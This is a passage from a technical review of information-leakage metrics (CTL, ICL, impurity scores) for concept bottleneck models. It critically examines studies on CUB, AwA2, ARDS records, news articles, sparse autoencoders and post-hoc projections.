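The first term on the right depends only on the data, so reducing the loss means increasing the information that $R$ adds. This derivation assumes clean separation and doesn't prove it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation tends to occur anyway, because networks favour simple solutions and it is simpler to read a concept from the variable that corrections change than to encode it again elsewhere.

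He tested this idea on a network with no concept loss. During training he assigned each of 22 neurons to a concept and set them to the annotated values when computing $L_{\mathrm{int}}$. The network became responsive to corrections, and the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, well above the chance level of 0.5 but below the 0.94 of models with a concept loss.

### What his experiments support

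The main experiments use a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent CBM, his low-leakage baseline, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 extra variables and was trained with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$.

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Task accuracy before corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |

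The hybrid model was also more accurate throughout the corrections. After several corrections, it did better than the independent model did with every concept corrected, so it must have used information outside the annotated concepts. Without $L_{\mathrm{int}}$, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections on this dataset. These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions.

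These results don't show that missing concepts account for the 26-percentage-point gap between the hybrid and independent models. Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true values of what appears to be the same 22 attributes, and it reached 83.6%. A model with perfect concept predictions could therefore beat the hybrid model without any leakage. Much of the independent model's shortfall must come from mistaken or poorly calibrated concept predictions, which the hybrid model can bypass with its extra variables. A dataset with near-perfect concept predictions, such as 3dshapes with some of its concepts removed, would better isolate the effect of missing concepts.

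*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* provides some evidence that leakage and accuracy need not rise together. It penalises the information that concepts carry about the input, and reports higher concept and class accuracy than existing concept-based methods, as well as higher class accuracy than a network without a bottleneck. Removing irrelevant information may help a model generalise, but the penalty cannot supply label information that is missing from an incomplete concept set.

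Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two heads use concepts in the same way. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck variables with the largest weights. The independent and hybrid models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. A hybrid model trained without $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ shared only 2.01.

This is good evidence that the two heads rank the concepts similarly, but it doesn't measure how much the hybrid prediction depends on concepts. The other 500 variables can have a large combined effect even if each weight is small. If each has a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1, together they add 25 to a species' score, while a concept with a weight of 2 adds at most 2. A direct test would replace the extra variables with their averages and record how much accuracy falls.

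He repeated the intervention experiments on four more datasets, with similar results for models that keep their leaked information after a correction. There were two exceptions. On a set of animal photographs, using nine of 85 concepts, soft CBMs trained with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ beat independent CBMs at first but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information. On SUN, a set of scene photographs with about 20 images per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the extra variables during training to stop the head relying on memorised examples.

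None of these experiments measures sufficiency or localisation. He says localisation is probably intractable to optimise directly when the vectors are large, and asks for general ways to measure benign leakage. For now, the evidence that a model's leakage is benign comes from the model's accuracy and its response to corrections.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a correction can increase the expected task loss by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact. The team comes from both sides of the dispute and includes Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of Parisini.

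Suppose a model predicts a bird's wingspan from its wing colour, which people have annotated, and its bill shape, which they haven't. All four combinations of colour and shape are equally common.

| Wings | Bill | Wingspan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Straight | 20 cm |
| Black | Hooked | 21 cm |
| Plain | Hooked | 30 cm |
| Black | Straight | 31 cm |

The wing variable is wrong for 1% of birds, and the residual variable is wrong about the bill for the same 1%. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency fails by only 0.08 bits. When the model mistakes a plain-winged, straight-billed bird for a black-winged, hook-billed one, it predicts 21 cm instead of 20. If a user then corrects the wings, the head receives "plain" and "hooked" and predicts 30 cm. The correction increases the error from 1 cm to 10 cm because the two mistakes had almost cancelled.

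Correcting a variable can do unlimited harm only if the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error. Correcting a yes-or-no variable changes only the cases where it was wrong, so classification accuracy can fall by at most the variable's error rate. This limit doesn't apply to probabilities, because correcting 0.8 to 1 changes the head's input even when the prediction was already right.

Verghese and colleagues also distinguish correcting every concept from correcting some of them. $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ trains the model only for the first case, but a user facing a hundred concepts will normally correct a few. Suppose the model mistakes black wings for brown, and the user switches on "black" without switching off "brown". The head then receives a combination that it may never have seen in training. (Many CUB experiments avoid this case by correcting related attributes together.)

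In their experiments, $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ reduced the harm from correcting everything but did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. They add a second loss that penalises any correction that increases the task loss along the way. They report that the two losses together made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with little drop in concept or task accuracy.

### What interpretability requires

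Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of a good concept-based model, not from measurement. Both sides accept that CEM vectors carry label information beyond their concepts, that this information raises accuracy when concepts are missing, and that a leaky model can respond well to corrections.

Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if a user can trace its output uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. Under this definition, any leakage that the head uses is a fault, even if the model responds well to corrections. If a flexible head can't predict the task from the annotations and no more annotations are available, they advise concluding that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based approach.

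Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by task accuracy, concept accuracy and response to corrections, and objects that broader claims about interpretability can't be tested without a definition of the term. This is a fair criticism of some earlier work, but Parisini and colleagues do give a definition, and a model fails it if it makes different predictions for two photographs with the same displayed concepts.

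His stronger, practical argument is that when the concepts are incomplete, a leak-free model gives an equally partial account of the world and is less accurate, so there is no reason to prefer it. The biopsy example suggests a reason. A doctor using a leak-free model knows that its recommendation doesn't reflect whether the cancer has spread, and can adjust for that. With a leaky model, the doctor can't tell whether the recommendation already reflects the spread, and might count the same evidence twice or not at all. Whether being able to adjust outweighs the accuracy gained from leakage depends on how often the doctor has relevant information that the concepts omit.

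Whether leakage is a fault also depends on its type. Barbiero and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, describe leakage as a curse for interpretability and a blessing for expressivity, but they consider leakage between concepts always undesirable, unlike task leakage. When the concept set is incomplete, storing unannotated information about the label can help a model predict that label. Storing the belly pattern in the black-wings vector helps much less when "striped belly" has its own vector. The rise in the other-concept score is therefore harder to defend than a high label score, if the rise exceeds what the relationships between the concepts would produce.

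In *Position*, the slides for his conference presentation, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists three charges against leakage: that it spoils interventions, reduces interpretability and encourages shortcuts or unfairness. He disputes only the first two. In his paper, he accepts that leaky models may respond badly to corrections when the data change, but treats shortcut learning as a problem of neural networks in general. That distinction matters little for the safety of a CEM deployed in a hospital, because the extra variables can carry a scanner's artefacts as easily as signs of disease, and the displayed concepts would look the same.

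## Uses of the scores on medical, image and language data

### Diagnosing lung failure from hospital records

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that doctors often miss or leave out of a patient's records. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to identify past cases so that researchers can study them. Its data come from 1,953 intensive-care patients with respiratory failure. A clinician read their notes and scans and decided that 1,030 had ARDS.

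The study compares two jointly trained CBMs. The standard one predicts 14 concepts, mostly scores for how badly an organ is failing, from measurements such as blood pressure and urine output. The other adds eight yes-or-no concepts, such as pneumonia and heart failure, which the language model Llama-3 extracted from the patients' notes. The model passes these eight directly to its head. On 50 new patients, the added concepts raised accuracy from 68% to 80%.

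An appendix lists CTL and ICL for each of the 14 concepts that both models predict. Averaging its values gives:

| Average score | Standard CBM | CBM with concepts from notes |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| ICL | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Average CTL was two thirds higher in the model with added concepts, with increases for eight concepts and decreases for four, but the paper describes CTL as not materially different between the models. It then applies the Leakage Criterion and concludes that the model with added concepts leaks less, because its ICL is lower. If the rise in CTL is real, the criterion doesn't rank the models, because one score rose and the other fell. ICL fell for ten concepts and rose for two, both of them respiratory scores, which matter a great deal for diagnosing ARDS.

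The differences between the models may also be noise, since the appendix gives no uncertainty intervals. If the scores come from a fifth of the patients, an unrelated variable split into ten equally full bins would get a label score of about 0.017 by chance. Some of this chance score would cancel in CTL, because many of the annotations here also take many values, but the rest could still be as large as the difference between the models.

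The main text's evidence for reduced leakage is that the mutual information between the true and predicted diagnoses nearly tripled. This quantity measures how good the predictions are, so a leak that improved them would also raise it. If half the patients have ARDS and both kinds of error are equally common, raising accuracy from 68% to 80% raises the mutual information from 0.10 to 0.28 bits, whatever the concept variables contain.

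Label information can also enter by a route that neither CTL nor ICL measures. One of the eight added concepts is Llama-3's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. The clinician who assigned the labels read the notes, so this concept may nearly duplicate the label, although the paper argues that the notes are less prone to leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labelling.

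The interventions are inconclusive because the researchers corrected concepts only for patients whom the model had misdiagnosed. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, any change to a wrong prediction makes it correct. In the standard CBM, setting several concepts to their true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Setting them to the average over all patients, which gives no information about the individual, fixed 26 missed cases and 40 false alarms.

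### Ten animal classifiers with similar accuracy

A *Rashomon set* is the collection of different models that are almost equally accurate on the same data. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* trains ten concept bottleneck models together and penalises them for giving similar concept values to the same image. The aim is to let users choose between models that reach the same answers in different ways. If one model relies on a dubious concept, a user can switch to another without retraining.

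Models can easily satisfy such a penalty through leakage, because their exact concept values can differ even when they agree on every concept after thresholding. The researchers checked for this on AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 yes-or-no attributes. They compared the ten models with others of the same design trained without the penalty, and included only models with similar accuracy.

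| Average over models | With diversity penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| ICL | 0.038 | 0.044 |

They conclude that the added diversity did not come with more leakage. The comparison suits this modest claim because both models use the same data, network and estimator. The CTL result is more reliable than the ICL result. The learned concepts are logits, so the denominator of ICL depends on how widely each model spreads its values, which the penalty could change.

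The scores are less reassuring when converted to bits. A label with 50 classes has an entropy of at most 5.6 bits, so a CTL of 0.157 is up to 0.89 bits of surplus information per variable, and 0.184 is up to 1.04 bits. The average variable may therefore contain about 1 bit of undisclosed information about the animal, which is the most a yes-or-no attribute could provide.

The paper also shows that the ten models use their concepts differently. The researchers took the logits of eight concepts relevant to tigers, such as "stripes" and "claws", and reversed the sign of five at a time. For a given set of five, some models lost no accuracy on tigers, while others lost up to 99.5%. The leakage scores don't depend on the head, so they don't reflect these differences.

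### Leakage and concept error in news articles

Moreau and colleagues used a leakage score to train a model. Their main example sorts news articles into sport, music, food and technology, using each article's abstract and photograph. They used a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to generate 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance". Other neural networks then annotated each article by measuring how similar its text and image were to each concept.

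These annotations are machine-generated numbers instead of human judgements, which changes what CTL measures. If the similarity score for "athletic performance" already encodes the article's topic, a learned concept that copies that score has a CTL of zero, because CTL measures only what the model adds to the annotation.

In a jointly trained model, the concepts with the largest errors had significantly higher CTL than the rest. Concepts with higher CTL also tended to have higher ICL. Moreau and colleagues took this as a sign that better concept prediction and less task leakage would reduce interconcept leakage.

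The link between leakage and error may arise partly because the annotations are continuous. If "athletic performance" is annotated as 0.60 for both an article about sport and an article about food, a model that outputs 0.65 for the sport article and 0.55 for the food article has leaked the topic and made two errors of 0.05. With yes-or-no annotations, as on CUB, a variable can leak a great deal and still have perfect concept accuracy, so the finding may not extend to ordinary CBMs.

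Their formula for ICL, which divides both terms by the entropies of the learned concepts, also affects which variables appear to leak. The original formula of Parisini and colleagues can fail to show a real excess, as an earlier example showed, and can also show an excess where there is none.

Suppose two annotations each have four equally common values, and so 2 bits of entropy, and they share 1 bit. If each learned concept keeps only the shared bit, nothing has leaked, because each concept is a function of its own annotation.

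| Formula | Calculation | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Parisini and colleagues | $1/1 - 1/2$ | 0.5 |
| Moreau and colleagues | $(1-1)/1$ | 0 |

For discrete variables, Moreau and colleagues' version is positive exactly when the learned concepts share more information than the annotations do, so it is the better test for an excess. Its size still depends on the entropy of the learned concepts. The ARDS and AwA2 studies give the original formula, so their ICL values aren't comparable with those for the news articles.

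### Training against CTL and then reporting it

Moreau and colleagues add the squared CTL difference to the training loss, so they need an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly as the network changes. Counting values in bins does not provide this, so they use *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves up to estimate how common values are in each region. An article adds to the estimated information if its concept value is more common within its topic than among all articles.

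Adding this loss reduced average CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy on the topics fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell substantially, although the loss has no term for it. Replacing the linear head with a more flexible one, which learns a separate curve for each concept and topic, reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. This agrees with Parisini and colleagues' finding that an overly simple head encourages leakage.

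A low CTL is weaker evidence when the model was trained to lower it. The width of the bell curves determines how fine a pattern the loss can detect. Under the rule Moreau and colleagues use, the width for 1,000 articles is about a quarter of the variable's standard deviation. A network could in principle reduce the loss by moving topic information into finer differences, which an evaluation with the same estimator would also miss.

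The interventions provide more independent support. On the news articles, only the new model's accuracy improved consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts. An independently trained CBM improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. A model that depended on topic information hidden in fine differences should have lost accuracy, because each correction erases those differences.

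On a 15-species version of CUB, with the larger of two networks, the model's CTL was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for the independent CBM, although Moreau and colleagues say that their model has much lower leakage than its competitors on every dataset. The independent CBM has a reported CTL of 0.922 on AG News, another set of articles, compared with 0.028 with the smaller network. The higher value would mean that a typical concept variable almost determines an article's topic. It is probably a misprint, but the paper's average rankings are correct only if it is counted as the worst result.

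### Limiting the information in a learned concept

Two other training methods restrict how much a learned concept can carry about anything, whether or not it helps to predict the label. They penalise different parts of the same equation. Since a learned concept is computed from the input alone, the chain rule gives

$$I(\hat{c}_i;x) = I(\hat{c}_i;c_i) + I(\hat{c}_i;x \mid c_i)$$

The first term on the right is information about the concept, and the second is everything else that the variable reveals about the image.

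The minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues penalises only the second term. Its encoder adds random noise to each learned value, which keeps the information finite. A loss then pulls the value towards a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This loss pushes all black-winged birds towards the same value, while the usual concept loss mainly requires their values to be high. The designer chooses how strongly to apply this loss.

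To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some annotated attributes from training and checked whether the learned concepts revealed them anyway. For each withheld attribute $n$, they estimated

$$\frac{I(n;\hat{c} \mid c)}{H(n)}$$

by comparing two classifiers, one that receives the annotated concepts and one that also receives the learned ones. The next table gives the average of this score over withheld attributes that are relevant to the task. The minimal CBM here has the strongest penalty they tried.

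| Dataset | Leakage, standard CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, standard CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

This score is closely related to the penalty. If every learned concept depends only on its own annotation, the learned concepts can't contain more information about a withheld attribute than the annotations do. A low score therefore confirms that the penalty worked, but it doesn't show that the model is better in other ways.

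The accuracy figures are an independent check. On the two synthetic datasets, MPI3D and 3dshapes, task accuracy fell to about the level of two other designs that restrict what reaches the head (24.2% and 29.7%), while concept accuracy stayed at 100%. The annotated concepts apparently allow little more task accuracy than that, so most of the standard CBM's near-perfect accuracy must have come from leakage.

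The penalty removed much less on photographs. The scores on CUB and AwA2 could also be low because the denominator is the attribute's whole entropy, including the part that the annotated concepts already account for. If those concepts account for 95% of the entropy, the score can't exceed 5%, however much the model leaks. Dividing by $H(n \mid c)$ instead would show what share of the available information had leaked.

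Interventions helped the minimal CBM more than most other models on CIFAR-10 and CUB when the penalty was weak or moderate. On AwA2, they had almost the same effect on all the models. Almudévar and colleagues also found that the oracle impurity score ranked models much as their leakage score did, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. They suggest using the impurity score to choose the strength of the penalty, since a designer normally has no withheld attributes to test.

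*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the left side of the equation, $I(\hat{c}_i;x)$, for all the concepts together. This term includes information about the concept itself, so the penalty works against the concept loss, and the result depends on the balance between them. The paper applies the penalty to several existing designs and judges them by accuracy, interventions and the two impurity scores, none of which measures information about the input.

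For a soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB, one version of the penalty reduced the oracle impurity score from 4.7% to 2.0% and the niche impurity score from 66.3% to 62.3%. Species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. For a hard, independent CBM, the oracle score fell only from 3.8% to 3.6%, which is consistent with that model having little leakage to remove.

The penalty should reduce the information that concepts carry about the input, but in the study's information-plane plots, ordinary CBMs had less of this information than the penalised ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary CBMs discard useful information along with the noise. The estimates may also be wrong, given the problems with information planes described earlier, or the penalty may improve the models for some other reason. Varying the penalty's strength gave inconclusive results. The lower impurity scores are evidence that the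 method helps, but they don't show that it helps by compressing the input.

### Features of a language model

A *sparse autoencoder* represents the internal activity of a neural network as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn without annotations, so they may spread a concept such as "birth city" over many features. AlignSAE, by Yang and colleagues, reserves one feature, or *slot*, for each annotated concept.

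One experiment tested the autoencoder on GPT-2 with questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question concerned one of six relations, such as a person's birth city or university. The autoencoder first learned to reconstruct GPT-2's activity using 10,000 ordinary features and six slots. Further training rewarded the correct slot for being the most active and penalised correlations between the slots and the ordinary features.

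Yang and colleagues used the mutual information gap to compare the result with a standard sparse autoencoder. They ran a second comparison on questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?"

| Task | AlignSAE | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Six relations | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Twenty relations | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The reported improvement is between nine times and infinity, but the infinite ratio comes only from dividing by zero. The gap itself is small, at 0.173. If the six relations are equally common and each question concerns exactly one, six perfect yes-or-no slots would score 0.93, which is below 1 because an active slot also rules out the other relations. A gap of 0.173 means either that the best feature captures much less than the whole relation or that another feature captures nearly as much of it.

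The standard autoencoder's score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. Its features might carry almost no information about a relation, or two of them might be equally informative about it. With thousands of features, a close runner-up is also more likely than in a CBM with a few dozen concepts. AlignSAE's training makes each slot informative and discourages the ordinary features from duplicating it, which is close to training for a higher gap directly.

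The strongest evidence for AlignSAE comes from changing the slots and observing GPT-2's answers. Switching the active slot from one relation to another changed the answer as intended in 94.8% of attempts on the six-relation task. This tests whether each slot affects GPT-2's answers as its relation should, which mutual information can't establish.

### Units of speech

Speech researchers use a normalised score to check units that a model has discovered for itself. HuBERT, which Hsu, Bolte and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from recordings without transcripts. It sorts short stretches of sound into numbered clusters, hides parts of the recording, and learns to predict the cluster numbers of the hidden parts. To find out whether the clusters correspond to speech sounds, or *phones*, the researchers aligned them with transcripts and calculated

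$$\frac{I(u;p)}{H(p)}$$

where $u$ is the cluster number and $p$ is the phone. This *phone-normalised mutual information* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the phone that the cluster removes.

The phone score has the same form as the own-concept score and likewise doesn't detect extra information in the clusters. A model with a separate cluster for every phone spoken by every speaker would score 1, although each cluster would also reveal who was speaking. Splitting a cluster in two can never lower the exact score, so comparisons are fairest between models with the same number of clusters. A researcher could detect the extra information by measuring how much the cluster reveals about the speaker once the phone is known.

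### How the studies report their scores

Most of these studies use the information scores as secondary evidence. The ARDS and AwA2 papers put CTL and ICL in appendices and base their main claims on accuracy or on the diversity of the models. The main evidence for AlignSAE is its ability to control GPT-2. The study by Moreau and colleagues is the exception, since lower leakage is one of its main results.

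The papers also differ in how fully they describe their estimators. The AwA2 study reports using nearest-neighbour estimators on held-out images. The ARDS appendix defines both scores but names no estimator. Moreau and colleagues describe the estimator in their training loss but do not say whether they also used it to calculate the scores in their results.

The studies also differ in how much they repeat their experiments. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* averages its accuracy figures over five runs, and Almudévar and colleagues give a spread with each result. The ARDS study and Moreau and colleagues give a single leakage value for each model and concept or dataset. The AwA2 study plots ten models, but those with the diversity penalty all come from one joint training run, so the spread among them doesn't show how much the average of 0.157 would vary between such runs.

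## Tests that disagree with the scores

CTL and ICL depend only on the learned concepts, the annotations and the task label. A model can therefore score well on both even if its predictions don't depend on the concepts, or its concepts depend on the wrong part of the image. Tests that use the head or the image can detect these faults.

### A near-zero score for concepts that the model ignores

The clearest case is the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters*, which had the near-zero scores discussed earlier. The benchmark's images show fictional robots, and the task is to tell "Glorps" from "Drents". The researchers wrote the rule, so they know which features matter. A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are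 usually Glorps.

The leakage scores come from models with an incomplete concept set. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training images show only six of these shapes, and the concept list has one entry for each of the six. In the test images, 40% of the robots have feet that no concept describes.

The researchers compared a standard CBM and a CEM with ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution, and the energy-based ECBM. They also intervened on the concepts in two ways, supplying either the correct values or the model's own values rounded to yes or no, which changed none of its answers about the concepts. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

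| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers supplied | Correct answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

ECBM calculates an *energy*, a number that is low when two things fit together, for each pairing of image, concepts and label. When it predicts, it gives the image-label energy a weight of 1 and the concept-label energy a weight of 0.01, so the concepts have almost no influence on the answer. After an intervention, these weights become 0 and 3, and the model predicts from the concepts alone.

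The near-zero CTL is correct, because ECBM's concept variables carry almost no extra information about the label. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the displayed concepts explain the prediction, even though a user who reads "round head, antennae, Glorp" would assume that the round head and antennae led to the label Glorp.

Supplying ECBM with its own concept answers lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points, and by 11.2 points when the concept list matched the rule. If the concepts had produced the prediction, confirming them would have changed nothing.

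The standard CBM shows the opposite disagreement. Its CTL is about 30 times ECBM's, yet confirming its answers made no difference, because its head learned from yes-or-no annotations and uses nothing finer than yes or no. Choosing between the two by CTL would therefore favour ECBM, whose displayed concepts play almost no part in its predictions.

The leakage scores come from one training run per model, while the intervention results are averages over ten runs. This matters for ECBM, whose accuracy before interventions had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs. But its low CTL results from its design, so other runs should also give low values.

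The CEM shows that a model can also carry information without using it. In each of four training runs, a classifier given only the CEM's concept vectors could tell pointy from flat feet in the unfamiliar shapes with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar shapes was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones. The CEM's own head was also trained only on familiar shapes, and in three of the four runs it hardly distinguished pointy from flat feet in the unfamiliar ones. An MI estimate on the vectors would include all of this information.

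CTL and the own-answer test work well together. If CTL is low and accuracy drops, the model seems to have another route to the label. If CTL is high and accuracy drops, the head is probably using leaked information, although unfamiliar input values can also cause a drop. If CTL is high and accuracy stays the same, the variables carry extra information that this head doesn't need.

### Decisions that rest on irrelevant concepts

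Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" to mean decisions that relevant information doesn't support. Their metric, *Irrelevant Concept Contribution* (ICC), is meant to quantify this.

A linear head, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds the results, can illustrate the idea, though the calculation here is not the paper's formula. Suppose a photograph gets 4 points for "crow": 1.8 from black wings, 0.8 from the shape of the bill and 1.4 from a red belly. Crows don't have red bellies, so 35% of the support for the answer comes from a concept that should not support it.

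A measure of this kind can disagree with CTL in both directions. A model that exactly copied the labels of Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 meaningless concepts would have a CTL of zero, although every contribution to its decisions would come from an irrelevant concept. If the black-wings variable identifies all 200 species, CTL would detect the leak, but a head can use that variable to recognise crows without any contribution from an irrelevant concept.

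Unlike MI, relevance also requires someone to decide which concepts may count towards each class, and whether, for example, the absence of a red belly is a good reason to answer "crow".

Schoen and colleagues call ICC the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly. This is true only under their definition of leakage, since Ragkousis and Parbhoo had already defined it as conditional mutual information in 2024. Schoen and colleagues' main finding is that a model can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively. Those concepts could still leak, so such a model also needs a CTL.

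### Concepts that are wrong on the task's own images

Annotating concepts is expensive, so many researchers add concepts to an already trained network. In these *post-hoc* CBMs, the original network $f$ stays fixed. A small layer $\pi_\theta$, the *concept projection*, turns the internal activations of $f$ into concept scores, from which a new head predicts the label. The concept labels for training this layer come from another dataset or from a vision-language model, such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase.

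Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a projection faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the task's own images:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\bigl[L(\pi_\theta(f(x)),c)\bigr]$$

where $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of those images with their true concepts, and $L$ is the concept error. The definition depends on what the projection can achieve. If the fixed network has discarded wing colour, the best available projection is faithful even though it can't recognise black wings.

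They first show that task accuracy can't settle the question. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, random projections were about as accurate as meaningful concept sets of the same size. If the activations vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random weighted sums give 50 equations with 50 unknowns, so a head can recover the activations and predict as the original network did.

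Their main test uses Elements, a set of synthetic images whose objects each have a shape, colour and texture. The task has 36 classes. They gave each projection's scores to two heads. One head learned from those scores, and the other, the oracle head, applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. In the table, *direction match* is the cosine similarity between the learned and true directions for a concept in the network's activations, where 1 means identical.

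| Images and concept labels used for training | Direction match | Concept accuracy on training labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, trained head | Task accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
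| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random errors | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case because it learned whatever the scores encoded. The oracle head's accuracy ranged from 1.00 to 0.04, which is close to guessing.

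Concept accuracy and the oracle head don't always agree. When all the objects in the training images had the concept, the projection classified only 70% of concepts correctly on the task images, yet the oracle head reached 0.99. The direction was almost exactly right, so the projection probably ranked the images correctly but put the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place. With Grounding DINO, an object detector that works from text descriptions, concept accuracy was 0.85 but the oracle head failed. Each image has only one shape, colour and texture, so a projection that nearly always outputs "no" can have high concept accuracy.

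Direction match is no better when used alone. It was 0.02 for the projection trained with random errors, even though that projection got 98% of concepts right.

Schmalwasser and colleagues say that concepts can be unfaithful without leakage, and that leakage can occur with faithful concepts. Both cases are easy to construct. A variable that is wrong about black wings at random is unfaithful, but it usually carries less information about the species than the annotation does, so its CTL is zero. A projection that can represent any probability and minimises log loss is faithful, because it gives the true probability of the concept for each image. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, CTL is positive for such a projection because that probability predicts the label much better than the yes-or-no concept does.

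The oracle-head test therefore doesn't contradict CTL. It should agree more closely with the own-concept score, which doesn't depend on the cutoff and is low for a variable that is nearly always "no". But this holds only if the annotations are correct and describe the task's images. If CLIP's labels serve as the annotations, a variable that copies them, mistakes included, has an own-concept score of 1 and a CTL of zero. The remedy is to have people annotate a sample of the task's images, calculate both scores on that sample, and test the oracle head if the correct rule is known.

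Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose warning signs. For concepts learned from another dataset, they train a classifier to distinguish the network's activations on that dataset from its activations on the task's images. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, they estimate the difference between the two sets of activations as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. This estimate requires no concept labels for the task, and it correlated above 0.9 with the projections' actual errors on new domains.

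When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the danger is systematic error, such as labelling every picture of water as "boat". The proposed measures are the size of the label errors and their correlation with the network's activations. Random errors do less damage. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a projection that fits them well gives about 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two.

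The correlation measure gave a questionable ranking. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. Yet the oracle head did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts than with those of the other two. These measures also require true concept labels, which could be used to test the concepts directly.

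*Measuring What Matters* reports that, on 25 CUB species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a model trained on CLIP's labels from 84.8% to 44.5%. Each figure comes from one run. Wrong concepts and leakage could both cause such a fall. On the robots, the own-answer test points mainly to leakage. For a model trained on CLIP's labels, supplying its own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and supplying the correct ones by 14.7, so most of the loss came from overwriting the exact values.

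### Which part of the image supports the concept

Species-level labels on CUB allow a model to predict a bird's wing colour without looking at its wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, went back to the annotations that crowdworkers made for individual photographs. These agree with the species-level labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. The two can disagree because the relevant part isn't visible, birds of the same species look different, or the annotator made a mistake.

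A model with 95% accuracy on the species-level labels must predict many attributes that the annotator didn't see in a given photograph. A small neural network given all 112 per-photograph annotations identified the species only 37.5% of the time, although the species-level labels for the same attributes determine the species completely.

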